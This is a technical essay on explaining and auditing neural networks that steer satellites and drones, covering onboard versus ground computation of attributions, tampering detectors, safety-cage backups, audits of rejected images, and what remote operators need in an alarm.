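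Once the inputs that most affect the detector's output are clear, spare computing power is better used for a more accurate detector, because more passes can make the explanation match the detector's calculation more closely without improving its detections.

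## Can a network that steers the vehicle be explained in real time?

A fault detector can raise an alarm and leave the next step to an operator, but a controller has to choose a new command at least once a second, and sometimes many times a second, so nobody can read an explanation before the vehicle moves.

Each command also depends on earlier ones. If $x_t$ is the set of measurements at step $t$, $\pi$ is the control network and $F$ is the physics of the vehicle, then

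$$a_t = \pi(x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = F(x_t, a_t)$$

An attribution explains the command $a_t$ and takes $x_t$ as given. Suppose a satellite brakes hard and the attribution gives the turning rate the top score. That score may be faithful, but the satellite was turning so fast because of a command 20 seconds earlier, which needs its own explanation.

### Learned controllers in orbit

On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned the small satellite InnoCube to a chosen direction. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, call this the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. The network learned through reinforcement learning, trying out commands in a simulator and receiving rewards for pointing the satellite correctly. Every second it takes in 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the turning rates, the wheel speeds and its own last command, and returns a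 torque for each of three reaction wheels.

The network ran on a microcontroller with a 40 MHz clock and 256 kB of memory, and one forward pass took about 38 ms. The flight software treated the network as a black box, and the team describes no method for explaining its commands.

The processor could have computed a simple explanation in the one second between commands. At 38 ms per pass, hiding eight groups of related inputs one group at a time would take 0.3 seconds, and exact Shapley values for four groups would take 0.6 seconds. Hiding all 39 inputs one at a time would take 1.5 seconds, which is longer than the interval, and LIME, with a thousand passes, would take 38 seconds. These estimates assume that the processor has little else to do.

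A second test involved slower decisions. In August 2026, Shield AI (2026) announced that Hivemind, its AI pilot for aircraft, had run on a NOVI Space satellite alongside software from the company Sedaro. According to Military Periscope's *Shield AI and Sedaro Test Artificial Intelligence on NOVI Satellite* (2026), Hivemind issued 189 commands in 24 hours to manage images, spacecraft health and pointing, while leading a constellation of six satellites. That averages about one command every eight minutes, slow enough to log a reason for each. The figures don't show whether Hivemind had learned these decisions from data or could explain them. Sedaro had used NOVI's SP240 onboard computer in an earlier test, but its use in the 2026 test is unconfirmed.

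### Replacing the network with a tree or a formula

Engineers can also try to understand the controller before launch. In distillation, a program runs the network in a simulator, records its command in each situation and fits a decision tree to the records. The first tree usually makes small errors that lead the vehicle into situations that never came up when the network was steering. The program therefore lets the tree steer, records the command the network would give in each of those situations, and refits the tree with these examples added.

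Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama used a version of this procedure in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). On three small tasks, including a form of Pong and balancing a pole on a cart, their trees performed as well as the networks. But each task had only a few possible commands, whereas the torque on a reaction wheel varies continuously.

A simple tree gives one fixed command per leaf, so smooth control takes many leaves. If every input is divided into ten ranges, two inputs take up to 100 leaves and six take up to a million. The pointing errors and turning rates on three axes already make six inputs. A well-fitted tree would need far fewer leaves, because it would divide the inputs finely only where the command changes quickly. Nobody could understand even a thousand leaves by reading them, but a program could check each one against a rule such as "never speed up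 a turn that is already faster than 10 degrees a second".

A formula can be much shorter. InnoCube's ordinary controller is one, and for a small turn about one axis it is approximately

$$\tau = -k_p \sin(\theta/2) - k_d\,\omega$$

where $\tau$ is the torque, $\theta$ the pointing error and $\omega$ the turning rate. The first term pushes the satellite towards the target and the second slows it down. With the published values of $k_p$ and $k_d$, a satellite that is 10 degrees off and not moving gets a push of 0.35 millinewton-metres. If it is already turning towards the target at 1.3 degrees a second, the two terms cancel, and at any higher speed the controller brakes.

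Djebko and colleagues flew the same series of turns with both controllers. They counted a turn as settled once the error on every axis stayed below 1 degree for 15 seconds.

| | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated turns that settled | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Varied turns that settled | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Error limit at which every turn settled | 1° | 1.8° and 2.0° |

This gap does not show how much performance is lost by making a controller readable, because engineers had hand-tuned the formula for a mission that only needed to point a reflector to within 17 degrees. The team presents the formula as a reference rather than a competitor. Both results also rely on gyroscopes alone, so they show how well each controller followed its sensors, not where the satellite was pointing.

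The formula may have done worse because its roll command is only a fifth as strong as the others, since the satellite is easier to turn about its long axis. For a roll error of 1 degree, it commands about 7 micronewton-metres, but the smallest torque listed for the wheels is 15. The roll error would have to exceed about 2.2 degrees before the wheels could respond properly. This fits the telemetry, where most of the remaining error was in roll. An engineer could find this fault with a pocket calculator and correct it by changing one number, whereas fixing a similar weakness in the network would probably require more training.

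### Recording decisions for later

InnoCube's ordinary telemetry also helped explain why the network took 132 seconds to settle a turn on 8 December 2025. The network had commanded a torque from one wheel, which didn't react for several seconds and then appeared to jump in speed. The same thing happened again shortly afterwards. The team could see this wheel fault by comparing the commands with the measured wheel speeds. An attribution would have shown only which inputs the network responded to.

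The telemetry contained one sample every two seconds, so it missed half of the network's decisions. Saving all 39 inputs and three commands as four-byte numbers would take 168 bytes per decision, or about 150 kB for a 15-minute experiment. With the inputs and the exact network, engineers can compute any attribution later. InnoCube can store several networks and switch between them, so the log should also record which one was in use.

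A controller that acts 50 times a second would produce 30 MB an hour at the same rate, so the satellite might have to save only key moments. Good triggers would be a sudden change of command, a measurement close to a safety limit, or a wheel that doesn't respond as commanded. The computer should keep a short rolling record so it can also save the seconds before the trigger, which usually contain the cause.

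Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plotted how much each input contributed to a drone's turn commands throughout a simulated flight. Their network steered the drone around obstacles using depth images and the distance and bearing to the goal. They calculated SHAP values for the turn command at every step and summed those for the image, which gave one value each for the image, distance and bearing.

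The plot is easy to follow and shows a sequence that no single attribution could. At one point, an obstacle forces the drone away from its goal. The score for the bearing grows in favor of turning back, while the score for the image stays high in the other direction and keeps the drone from turning into the obstacle. Once the obstacle is behind the drone, the bearing outweighs the image.

The sum of the scores differed from the actual command by a small constant, which Hickling and colleagues interpret as a tendency to turn left. That may be a misreading. A constant gap is expected because SHAP values leave out the network's average output over a set of reference examples. If those examples included more left turns than right, the gap would point left even for an unbiased network.

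### Explanations read by software

A program can read attributions as fast as the vehicle can compute them. ESA's project *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* aims to use attributions to detect tampering with the inputs of guidance, navigation and control software. An attacker can sometimes make a network give a wrong answer by changing a camera image too slightly for a person to notice. The tampered image may lead the network to rely on unusual parts of its input, and a second network can learn to recognise the resulting change in the attributions.

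Hickling and colleagues built two such detectors for their drone, again in simulation. The first uses the attribution of every pixel in the last five depth images. The second tracks 48 values from a layer inside the network over ten steps.

| | Every pixel | Inner layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution values per step | 163,840 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90–91% |
| Time to choose a command | 0.052 s | 0.056 s |
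| Time to compute the attributions | 13.33 s | 0.019 s |
| Time to run the detector | 0.162 s | 0.001 s |

Moving to the inner layer made computing the attributions about 700 times as fast and improved the detector's accuracy. The ratio is more informative than the times because the paper doesn't name the computer, and its text gives about 21 seconds for the slower method instead of 13.

Without an additional system that pushed it away from obstacles, the drone completed 80 per cent of its normal flights, but only 35 per cent when there was tampering for five steps in a row. The paper compares the 35 per cent with 97 per cent in normal flight, which is less fair because the system was on for those normal flights.

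The accuracy figures combine missed tampering with false alarms, and half of the test cases were tampered with. In real flight, tampering would be rare. If a fraction $p$ of steps is tampered with, the detector catches a share $r$ of them and a share $q$ of normal steps raises a false alarm, then the probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$P = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)q}$$

If the 90 per cent accuracy applies equally to steps with and without tampering, the detection rate is $r = 0.9$ and the false-alarm rate is $q = 0.1$. With tampering in one step out of 1,000, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. The program stops the drone at every alarm, so at ten steps a second, false alarms would stop it about once a second.

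Results for spacecraft look better. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2023, with two co-authors from ESA) studies a spacecraft that approaches a satellite from 60 metres to 10 metres. A network estimates the satellite's position and orientation from camera images, and simple guidance software uses the estimate to steer. In simulation, tampering with 15 or more images in a row during the last 30 metres usually made the spacecraft miss its target point, unless the changes were very weak.

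The detector's average accuracy in simulation was reported as 99.21 per cent, though the 15 results listed average 99.5. With the strongest tampering, it made no errors on three simulated approaches, which by the test's design included roughly 3,000 untouched images, so false alarms must have been very rare there. Accuracy fell to between 97 and 99 per cent for the weakest tampering, probably because the detector failed to detect some of it, but changes that weak never made the spacecraft miss its target in the guidance test.

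On photographs of a scale model in a laboratory, the detector's accuracy averaged 96.29 per cent, or about one error in 27 images. If it misclassified untouched images at that rate, a camera taking one image a second would raise a false alarm about twice a minute. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but consecutive images look alike, so the detector may misclassify several in a row.

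It is less clear that the detector needs explanations at all. Wang and colleagues compute the attributions for a layer of 1,000 values just before the network's nine outputs. If each output is a weighted sum of those values, as their diagram suggests, the SHAP value of input $j$ for output $i$ is

$$\phi_{ij} = w_{ij}(z_j - \bar z_j)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is a fixed weight, $z_j$ the current value and $\bar z_j$ its average over the reference images. This takes only 9,000 multiplications, so the running time would be negligible next to that of the image network. But the attributions would then be the layer's own values, shifted and rescaled, and a detector that read the 1,000 values directly would have the same information. The drone's attributions pass through further layers and could contain more, but Hickling and colleagues don't compare their detector with one that reads the 48 values themselves.

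An operator would also learn little from such an alarm, which indicates only that the attributions look abnormal. The network that raises it is as opaque as the one it monitors, and either an attack or glare on the lens could trigger it. The vehicle must still do something after the alarm, and Hickling and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to recover the correct command.

### A simple backup

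Engineers can instead accept that they don't understand the network and limit what it can do. A monitor checks a few measurements against fixed limits and hands control to a simple backup if the vehicle gets too close to a limit. Only the monitor and the backup need thorough verification.

InnoCube carried a basic form of this, called the Safety Cage. It capped the speed and torque of the wheels, and would have switched the network off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second on any axis. At full capacity, one wheel could spin the satellite about its long axis roughly once every two seconds. Capped at 700 revolutions a minute, that wheel could add at most about 24 degrees a second from a standstill, whatever the network commanded. That is still above the 20-degree limit, so the automatic shutoff was still necessary.

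After a shutdown, the satellite would have drifted with its wheels idle until an operator reset it. Drifting is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles. The Safety Cage never had to intervene, so the flight tested the network but not the switch to idle.

Other vehicles can't simply let go. A drone has to keep flying, and a spacecraft near another one has to stop or back away. At speed $v$, with a reaction time $t_r$ and braking acceleration $b$, stopping takes a distance of

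$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

With a reaction time of 2 seconds and braking at 0.02 metres per second squared (invented values), a spacecraft approaching at 1 metre a second needs 27 metres to stop, and one approaching at 0.2 metres a second needs 1.4 metres. The monitor has to take over before the remaining distance falls below the stopping distance $d$, so if the backup brakes weakly, the network has to fly slowly or hand over early. The monitor also needs its own distance sensor, because a tampered camera image could otherwise mislead both it and the network.

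Verification also has limits. Engineers can prove that a formula like InnoCube's brings an ideal satellite to rest at its target, but the proof assumes that the wheels respond to commands. InnoCube's wheels sometimes did not respond for up to 20 seconds after being switched on. Djebko and colleagues list formal verification among the subjects that need more research.

A backup explains very little. Its log can show that the turning rate passed 20 degrees a second at a certain time, which explains the handover but not the network's mistake. If the network performs badly within the limits, as when InnoCube took 132 seconds to settle, there is no handover to log. For a vehicle that must act within a second, a backup is still better protection than an explanation, because it works whether or not anyone understands the network. Engineers can then use the recorded inputs and commands to look for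 the cause before they give the network control again.

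## Should the explanation be computed on board or on the ground?

If a satellite sends down the inputs to a decision, engineers can run an identical copy of the model on the ground and explain that copy instead. This approach, called ground replay, removes most of the limits on computing. Engineers can try several explanation methods, change the "normal" values and rerun the model whenever a new question comes up, whereas the satellite can use only the methods its designers installed.

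A flight computer can be much slower than a computer on the ground. AEGIS is a program that picks rocks for the Mars rover Curiosity to study. Before JPL sent it to the rover, Estlin, Gaines and colleagues (2014) predicted in *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer* that it would need several minutes to choose a target on Curiosity's RAD750 processor. It needed less than a second on a four-core desktop computer.

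### What an exact replay requires

Replaying a decision on the ground explains it only if the ground copy of the model does the same calculation as the satellite did. The copy needs the same weights, arithmetic, inputs and internal state, and the satellite's memory must have been free of errors.

The weights are usually on the ground already, because engineers uploaded them. But if a model learns in flight, the satellite has to send its new weights too. A million weights at one byte each would take about 14 minutes to send at 9,600 bits a second. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a spacecraft that turned to follow the Moon in January 2026 using a network it had trained on board. ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS* reports that researchers also trained a cloud detector in flight on a D-Orbit spacecraft.

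The arithmetic on the ground can differ from the arithmetic on board even when the weights match. The Myriad X chip on Italy's HEO satellites needs 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating-point numbers. Thind and colleagues describe software that converts networks for the chip and merges some of their layers, so the replay has to use the converted network. Even then, floating-point sums, unlike integer sums, can depend on the order of addition. Just above 2,048, the 16-bit format can hold only even numbers, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. Such a difference could push a score across the alarm threshold if it was already close. Engineers can avoid most of these problems by running the replay on a duplicate of the flight board. The AEGIS team used JPL's close double of the whole Curiosity rover for testing.

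An explanation computed on the ground must use the exact inputs the network received, and ordinary telemetry may not contain them. InnoCube's telemetry, for instance, missed half of its network's decisions. Image compression can change pixel values, and some satellites adjust a picture before analysing it, so the copy on the ground needs the same adjustment.

Internal state is easy to leave out of the record. The spacecraft that followed the Moon passed each measured position through a Kalman filter, so its commands also depended on earlier images. A filter that tracks position and speed in two directions typically stores four estimates and a 4-by-4 table of their uncertainties. At four bytes each, those 20 numbers would add only 80 bytes to the record.

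If radiation has damaged the weights on board, replay can't reproduce the network's output, because the ground copy is intact. This mismatch is useful if the satellite also sends its original output. If the satellite reports an alarm score of 0.94 and the replay gives 0.12, engineers know that one of the conditions has failed and that the wheel may be healthy, which an explanation computed on board would not reveal.

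### How much data a replay needs

The table compares four kinds of record. The times are calculated and exclude error correction and message headers. FUNcube-1 transmits its telemetry at 1,200 bits a second, and 30 megabits a second is the lower end of the typical range for a small satellite's faster radio.

| Record | Size | 1,200 bits/s (FUNcube-1) | 9,600 bits/s | 30 megabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
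| Telemetry window, 16 channels × 16 readings, 2 bytes each | 512 bytes | 3.4 s | 0.4 s | under 1 ms |
| Thumbnail, 64 × 64 pixels, 8 bits each | 4 kB | 27 s | 3.4 s | about 1 ms |
| InnoCube's controller, every decision for 15 minutes | 151 kB | 17 min | 2 min | 0.04 s |
| Image, 4,096 × 4,096 pixels, 12 bits each | 25 MB | 47 h | 5.8 h | 6.7 s |

Replay therefore needs little downlink for telemetry. Sending an attribution instead of the readings may not save any downlink, because a method that scores each reading produces 256 scores for a window of 256 readings. Engineers can compute the scores from the readings but can't recover the readings from the scores, so the readings are a better use of the same 512 bytes. The spacecraft can still send a short evidence packet like Delfi Twin's before the readings.

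Images are much harder to send to the ground. At 9,600 bits a second, sending one image would take 35 ten-minute contact windows, or nearly nine days at four windows a day. The faster radio could send about 360 images in 40 minutes of daily contact, but a camera that takes one image a second produces that many in six minutes.

The HEO satellites' maps of burnt land can come from the onboard network or from raw images processed on the ground, depending on urgency, data quality and cloud cover. If a satellite sends only the map to save time, engineers can't replay the decision, even though a mistake in an emergency could do the most harm. Sending the raw image later would let them replay it.

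ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* says the original plan for Φsat-2 was to transmit the results of the onboard applications. While preparing the satellite for service, the team decided to also supply less processed images, to make the mission more interesting to AI developers. Those images could also help people check the results, although an exact replay would still need the pixels that the network received.

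### When the satellite deletes the picture

Replay is hardest for image selection, because the satellite deletes the input. Φ-Sat-1 was designed to send only pictures with less than 70 per cent cloud. Its camera could collect terabytes of data, according to eoPortal's *PhiSat-1*, so sending everything was impractical in the long term.

ESA's *Cloud mask from ɸ-sat-1* (2020) shows one of the network's outputs, a map coloured by the probability of cloud. Such a map explains a rejection fairly well because it shows which areas the network classified as cloud. A person also needs the original image to check whether the network was right.

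eeNews Europe's *First satellite with AI on board uses Intel chip* reports that the team trained the network on synthetic data derived from earlier missions because no pictures from the new camera existed yet. This gave the team a particular reason to check the network's decisions. For the initial verification in orbit, the satellite saved every image and recorded the network's decision on each one, so the team could compare them on the ground (SatNews (2020) describes the same procedure).

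This check can find both cloudy pictures that the network would keep and clear ones that it would delete. Once deletion begins, operators can see only the cloudy pictures it kept. Snow and cloud look alike in ordinary colour images, so a cloud filter that passed its tests in summer could delete clear pictures all winter, and the only sign on the ground might be that fewer pictures arrived.

### Choosing a rock on Mars

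AEGIS chooses what to measure instead of what to delete. Curiosity's laser instrument, ChemCam, can analyse a rock up to seven metres away, but scientists normally have to see a picture before they can choose one. AEGIS can choose as soon as a drive ends. It takes a picture, looks for closed outlines that are probably rocks, and measures each one's size, brightness, shape and position. After removing those that are out of range or otherwise unsuitable, it ranks the rest by a score:

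$$f = \beta_1\alpha_1x_1 + \beta_2\alpha_2x_2 + \dots + \beta_n\alpha_nx_n$$

Each $x$ is a measured property. Scientists set $\alpha$ to 1 if they want a high value and −1 if they want a low one, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the property matters.

In an invented example, scientists want large, bright rocks and give size a weight of 1 and brightness a weight of 0.5. A rock with a size of 0.8 and a brightness of 0.4 scores 1.0. A smaller, brighter rock with values of 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.95. The first rock ranks higher because of its size, and the terms of the sum show this without any post hoc method. A record of both rocks' properties would take a few dozen bytes.

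The team usually set the outline finder to avoid false detections, which also makes it miss some real rocks. Those rocks are missing from the list and have no scores, so scientists need the picture to notice them.

At least some of these pictures reach Earth. NASA JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* shows one from July 2016 with the chosen target marked, next to the close-up that ChemCam then took. A full image of this kind is a little over 1 MB, much easier to send than the 25 MB image in the table. With the picture and the settings, engineers can rerun the whole target selection.

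Results from Mars also suggest that AEGIS chose well. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that AEGIS selected the most desired material more than 93 per cent of the time over 2.5 kilometres of driving, compared with about 24 per cent expected without intelligent targeting. Scientists still chose most of ChemCam's targets, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Mars Rover Can Choose Laser Targets on Its Own*.

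### Pictures that the satellite never takes

A satellite can also avoid clouds before it takes the main picture. JPL tested this method, called Dynamic Targeting, on the small satellite CogniSAT-6 in the summer of 2025. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees, photographs the area ahead and then tilts back, which leaves 60 to 90 seconds to choose where to point the camera (NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter*).

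The image analysis has to finish within six seconds, as Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, explain. A neural network marks the cloudy pixels, and the program averages them along the direction of flight. This gives one cloud value, $c_j$, for each position $j$ across the satellite's path. If the main picture covers $w$ positions, the program picks the starting position with the lowest total:

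$$k^* = \arg\min_k \sum_{j=k}^{k+w-1} c_j$$

It then looks up the matching roll angle in a table that engineers computed on the ground.

The cloud values could explain the final choice in very little data. A hundred of them at one byte each would take 100 bytes, and an operator could see from them that the clearest strip was on the left. The operator would need the look-ahead picture to see that the network had mistaken snow for cloud. That picture reached the ground from at least one test, over Brazil in July 2025.

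*Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the camera's colour bands did not line up when it looked 50 degrees ahead, so the team switched to a network that used a single band. The picture matters because an engineer can see this misalignment in it, whereas an attribution might show only that the network had relied on odd areas.

The same presentation contrasts rejecting a picture after taking it with never taking it. Never taking it saves storage, downlink and turning time, but leaves auditors without the picture. Their best remaining evidence is the look-ahead picture, which is distorted and which the satellite reads out at reduced detail to save time.

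The team also planned to send some results through other satellites. Such links can provide constant contact but carry only kilobytes per second, so they suit short notifications. An explanation could reach the ground this way within minutes, and the picture could follow by the ordinary downlink.

### Auditing the discarded images

A satellite can send a reason code or a thumbnail for each picture it rejects, or send a random few of the rejected pictures in full. Each option uses much less bandwidth than sending every picture in full.

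A reason code might contain the estimated cloud cover, the limit and the network version in a few bytes. It lets operators notice a sudden rise in rejections, or many pictures just over the limit. But if the network is wrong about the cloud, the reason code is wrong too.

Thumbnails provide independent evidence. One full image takes as much data as 6,144 of the 64-by-64 thumbnails in the table. With CogniSAT-6's 5-metre pixels, each thumbnail pixel would be 320 metres across, which is fine enough to recognise a bank of cloud but not a ship. Engineers can't use thumbnails for an exact replay, because the network would receive a different input.

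Full copies of a few rejected pictures, chosen at random, let engineers estimate how often the filter is wrong. If a fraction $q$ of rejections are mistakes, the chance of finding none in $n$ samples is $(1-q)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the largest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 correct rejections in a row, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Sending 300 full images at 30 megabits a second takes 34 minutes. With 40 minutes of contact a day, that is less than 1 per cent of the contact time over three months.

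Random samples are poor at finding rare mistakes. If the filter misclassifies a volcanic plume as cloud once in 10,000 rejections, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including that mistake. Adding borderline cases helps only if the network had low confidence in the mistaken decision, and Tolay's attack detectors made most of their misses with high confidence. The calculation above assumes a random sample, so it must exclude the borderline pictures.

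Thumbnails would be more useful if the satellite waited before deleting the full images. A 64 GB memory can hold about 2,500 of these images, so the satellite could keep its recent rejections until operators had looked at the thumbnails and requested any images they wanted. For Dynamic Targeting, the equivalent of a random sample is to photograph a few places that the program classifies as too cloudy.

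### A CubeSat detector with two kinds of explanation

For telemetry, the preprint *An Interpretable Anomaly Detection and Identification Framework for Onboard ADCS Fault Management* includes both a detector on a flight-type processor and explanations of its alarms. The satellite is a simulated 10-centimetre cube that rotates itself with magnetorquers, coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field. Its sensors include magnetometers, which measure that field. The team added artificial faults to the signals and sent the altered signals to an STM32F446RE, a microcontroller of a kind that has flown on small satellites.

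The detector is a neural network with only 665 parameters. It examines a two-second window of the last 20 readings from 15 channels, and it caught 94.75 per cent of the faulty windows. If it raises an alarm, a set of simple weighted formulas identifies the faulty channel. The two models occupied 17.37 kB of permanent memory, and running them with the attitude controller took 88 ms on average.

The team applied Grad-CAM to this network and SHAP to three tree-based detectors that never ran on the chip. For locating faults, two of those model types took 5.4 and 14.7 MB, far too much for the chip. The explanations almost certainly ran offline. The preprint doesn't state where they ran, but it lists only the controller, the detector and the fault locator as running on the microcontroller, and it gives no running time or memory use there for Grad-CAM or SHAP. The 88 ms is therefore not evidence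 that the chip can produce explanations at that speed.

Offline explanation was a reasonable choice. At two bytes a reading, one window takes 600 bytes, which a 9,600-bit-a-second link can send in half a second. False alarms could still overwhelm the link. The published scores imply that about 5 per cent of normal windows raise an alarm, or one every two seconds at ten windows a second. Sending each of those windows would produce 26 MB a day, as much as sending every reading once and nine times what the link could carry in 40 minutes of contact a day. The satellite would have to merge repeated alarms or use a stricter threshold.

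The explanations were more useful for studying the detector than for locating faults. The team spread the faults about evenly over the 15 channels, so the three magnetometer channels would have received about 20 per cent of the total attribution if each score had pointed to the faulty channel. They received 55–60 per cent. The network may rely on the magnetometers even when the fault is elsewhere, because the controller links the signals. An operator should therefore use the fault locator, which ran on board, to identify the faulty channel.

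SHAP also ranked the magnetometers highly, which the team considers strong evidence. This supports the idea that magnetometer signals contain real information about faults, but it doesn't test the fidelity of Grad-CAM, because the team applied SHAP to different models. SHAP did help explain a false alarm in one of the tree models. The coils had been unusually active while the magnetometer readings varied little, a normal state that the model had confused with a fault. Engineers can use such a finding to improve the next version, but they don't need it during the flight.

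### When the explanation has to be on board

Onboard explanation is necessary when another program will act on it before the next contact. Hickling and colleagues' tampering detector, for example, needs attributions while the drone is flying. A fast onboard decision doesn't by itself require an onboard explanation. NewsBreak's *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) relays Ubotica's claim that a satellite detected a ship and scheduled its own follow-up observation. If the satellite saved the inputs, engineers could explain that choice later.

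The satellite also has to compute the explanation itself if it will not keep the inputs, as with pictures it deletes and readings it overwrites with newer ones. The same can be true if the network keeps learning, because the weights that produced an earlier decision may be gone. For a deleted picture, a 7-by-7 heatmap at one byte per cell would add only 49 bytes to the thumbnail.

A long period without contact is a reason to compute the explanation on board if a crew or a program there needs it. If the only readers are on Earth, the spacecraft can usually store the inputs until contact returns, since 1,000 telemetry windows take up just 512 kB. The link may also be too slow to send the inputs when contact returns. A distant spacecraft in safe mode might manage only 10 bits a second, at which one 512-byte window takes nearly seven minutes. A 20-byte message with the suspected fault, the most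 important sensor and the model version would take 16 seconds, and the spacecraft could send the stored inputs for a replay once the faster link was working again.

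## What do remote operators need to be told?

A distant spacecraft in safe mode may have room for only 20 bytes in its first message, so its designers have to decide which facts an operator would need first. When an alarm arrives, the operator has to judge whether the fault is real and whether to send a command before the contact ends. Once engineers know the cause, the operator also has to decide how much to trust the same detector next time.

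### How long the operator has

*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021), a JPL study, explains that the time operators have depends mostly on the type of mission. Data from an Earth satellite can arrive with almost no delay during a contact, but some missions have hardly anyone watching unless something goes wrong. A controller called at night may have ten minutes before a low-orbit satellite drops below the horizon, and may know nothing about what happened to it over the past day. The alarm therefore has to come with the state of the whole satellite, including its battery charge, pointing and whether it has entered safe mode.

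Radio signals take about four hours to travel between Neptune and Earth, so a spacecraft there would wait at least eight hours for its team to respond to a fault. A Mars rover usually stops when something goes wrong, which gives its team time to think, but a spacecraft flying past a moon can't stop, so its software has to handle the fault without the team's help. The team then has to work out what the software did and what condition the spacecraft is in, often with a deadline for sending the next plan.

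A drone pilot has only seconds to read a warning about a failing motor. Most people read about four words a second, so a 30-word report would take more than seven seconds, while "Motor 2 failing, landing now" takes just over one. The drone can log the evidence behind that message for engineers to read after the flight.

### Separating faults from harmless surprises

Many unusual events on a satellite are harmless. Kotowski and colleagues' *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) contains telemetry in which experts have labelled both harmless unusual events and anomalies. Its tests are designed around the needs of engineers at ESA's operations centre. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) lists how many of each there are for the two missions used in the tests.

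| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry channels | 76 | 100 |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare but normal events | 78 | 613 |

If a detector flagged every event in the last two rows, 60 per cent of its alarms on Mission 1 would be real, but fewer than 5 per cent on Mission 2. An operator on Mission 2 would have to dismiss about 20 harmless events for every anomaly. The most useful fact to include in an alarm may therefore be one that lets the operator dismiss the alarm, such as that a command ran at the same moment or that a similar event last month turned out to be normal.

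The benchmark's main score also penalises false alarms more heavily than missed faults. If $P$ is the share of alarms that are real and $R$ is the share of faults that the detector finds, the score is

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

A detector with $P = 0.9$ and $R = 0.6$ scores 0.82. Swapping the two values lowers the score to 0.64, although the ordinary F1 score is 0.72 in both cases.

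The evaluation also checks whether the detector identifies the right channels and subsystems, whether it raises one alarm per fault or many, and whether the alarm comes at the right time. A detector with a residual for each channel can supply the channels and times directly, unlike a network with a single score for the whole satellite.

Comparisons with past events also depend on having enough records. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* notes that control centres rarely have complete fault records, or years of telemetry before monitoring has to begin. In the first months of a mission, an alarm should therefore include how much normal data it relies on, because "highest current in three weeks" is much weaker evidence than "highest current in three years".

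### One wheel alarm in three forms

The reaction wheel from the first section shows how much the form of an alarm matters. Its current has risen from 0.20 to 0.32 amperes over three days, which is still below the ordinary alarm limit of 0.50 (all numbers are invented).

| Form | Message |
|---|---|
| Score | Wheel 3, anomaly score 0.94, 04:12. |
| Attribution list | Wheel 3, anomaly score 0.94, 04:12. Current 0.7, temperature 0.2, speed 0.1. |
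| Evidence report | Wheel 3 current 0.32 A, expected 0.20 A. Excess growing by 0.04 A a day for three days. No turn under way. Other wheels within 0.01 A of expected. Wheel 3 is 2 °C warmer than usual. Pointing normal, wheel still in use. Spare not started because current is below 0.50 A. |

The growth rate helps the operator decide whether to act during this contact. If the current keeps rising at the same rate, it will reach the limit in four and a half days, so the operator can request more data now and decide tomorrow. If it were rising by 0.04 amperes an hour, it would reach the limit in four and a half hours, possibly before the next contact, and the operator should start the spare immediately. A detector that uses only the latest readings could give both cases the same score and attributions.

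| Operator's question | Score | Attribution list | Evidence report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which unit is affected? | yes | yes | yes |
| Could a normal turn explain it? | no | no | yes |
| Can it wait until the next contact? | no | no | yes, if the trend continues |
| What has the satellite already done? | no | no | yes |
| Why did it not switch to the spare? | no | no | yes |
| Which readings raised the score? | no | yes | no |
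| Has this detector usually been right? | no | no | no |

The evidence report leaves out how the network reached its score. Suppose a separate program wrote the report by picking the readings furthest from normal, while the network's score depended mainly on the wheel's speed. The readings would be accurate and persuasive, but the report would give the wrong reason for the alarm. Including the three attribution scores would reveal the mismatch and add only a few bytes. An interpretable detector avoids this problem.

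Operators can't judge from a single message how far to trust an alarm. The ground team has to keep a record of earlier alarms and their causes, and show it next to the new one. If an operator can see that eight of the detector's last ten alarms were real, that is a better basis for trust than a fluent explanation of the new alarm.

### When many outcomes are normal

Operators of most spacecraft can check what happened the day before against the commands they sent. Mars rovers' activities normally differ only slightly from the plan, according to *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021). Onboard planning weakens this check because the software can change the plan after the team has sent it. Gaining the trust of operators and scientists was one of two main concerns at a 2017 JPL workshop on such missions.

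Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) summarise two years of work on the problem in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*. A small change in the spacecraft or its surroundings can lead to a very different set of activities that day, and either set may be what the team wanted. An unexpected activity is therefore no longer a reliable sign of a fault.

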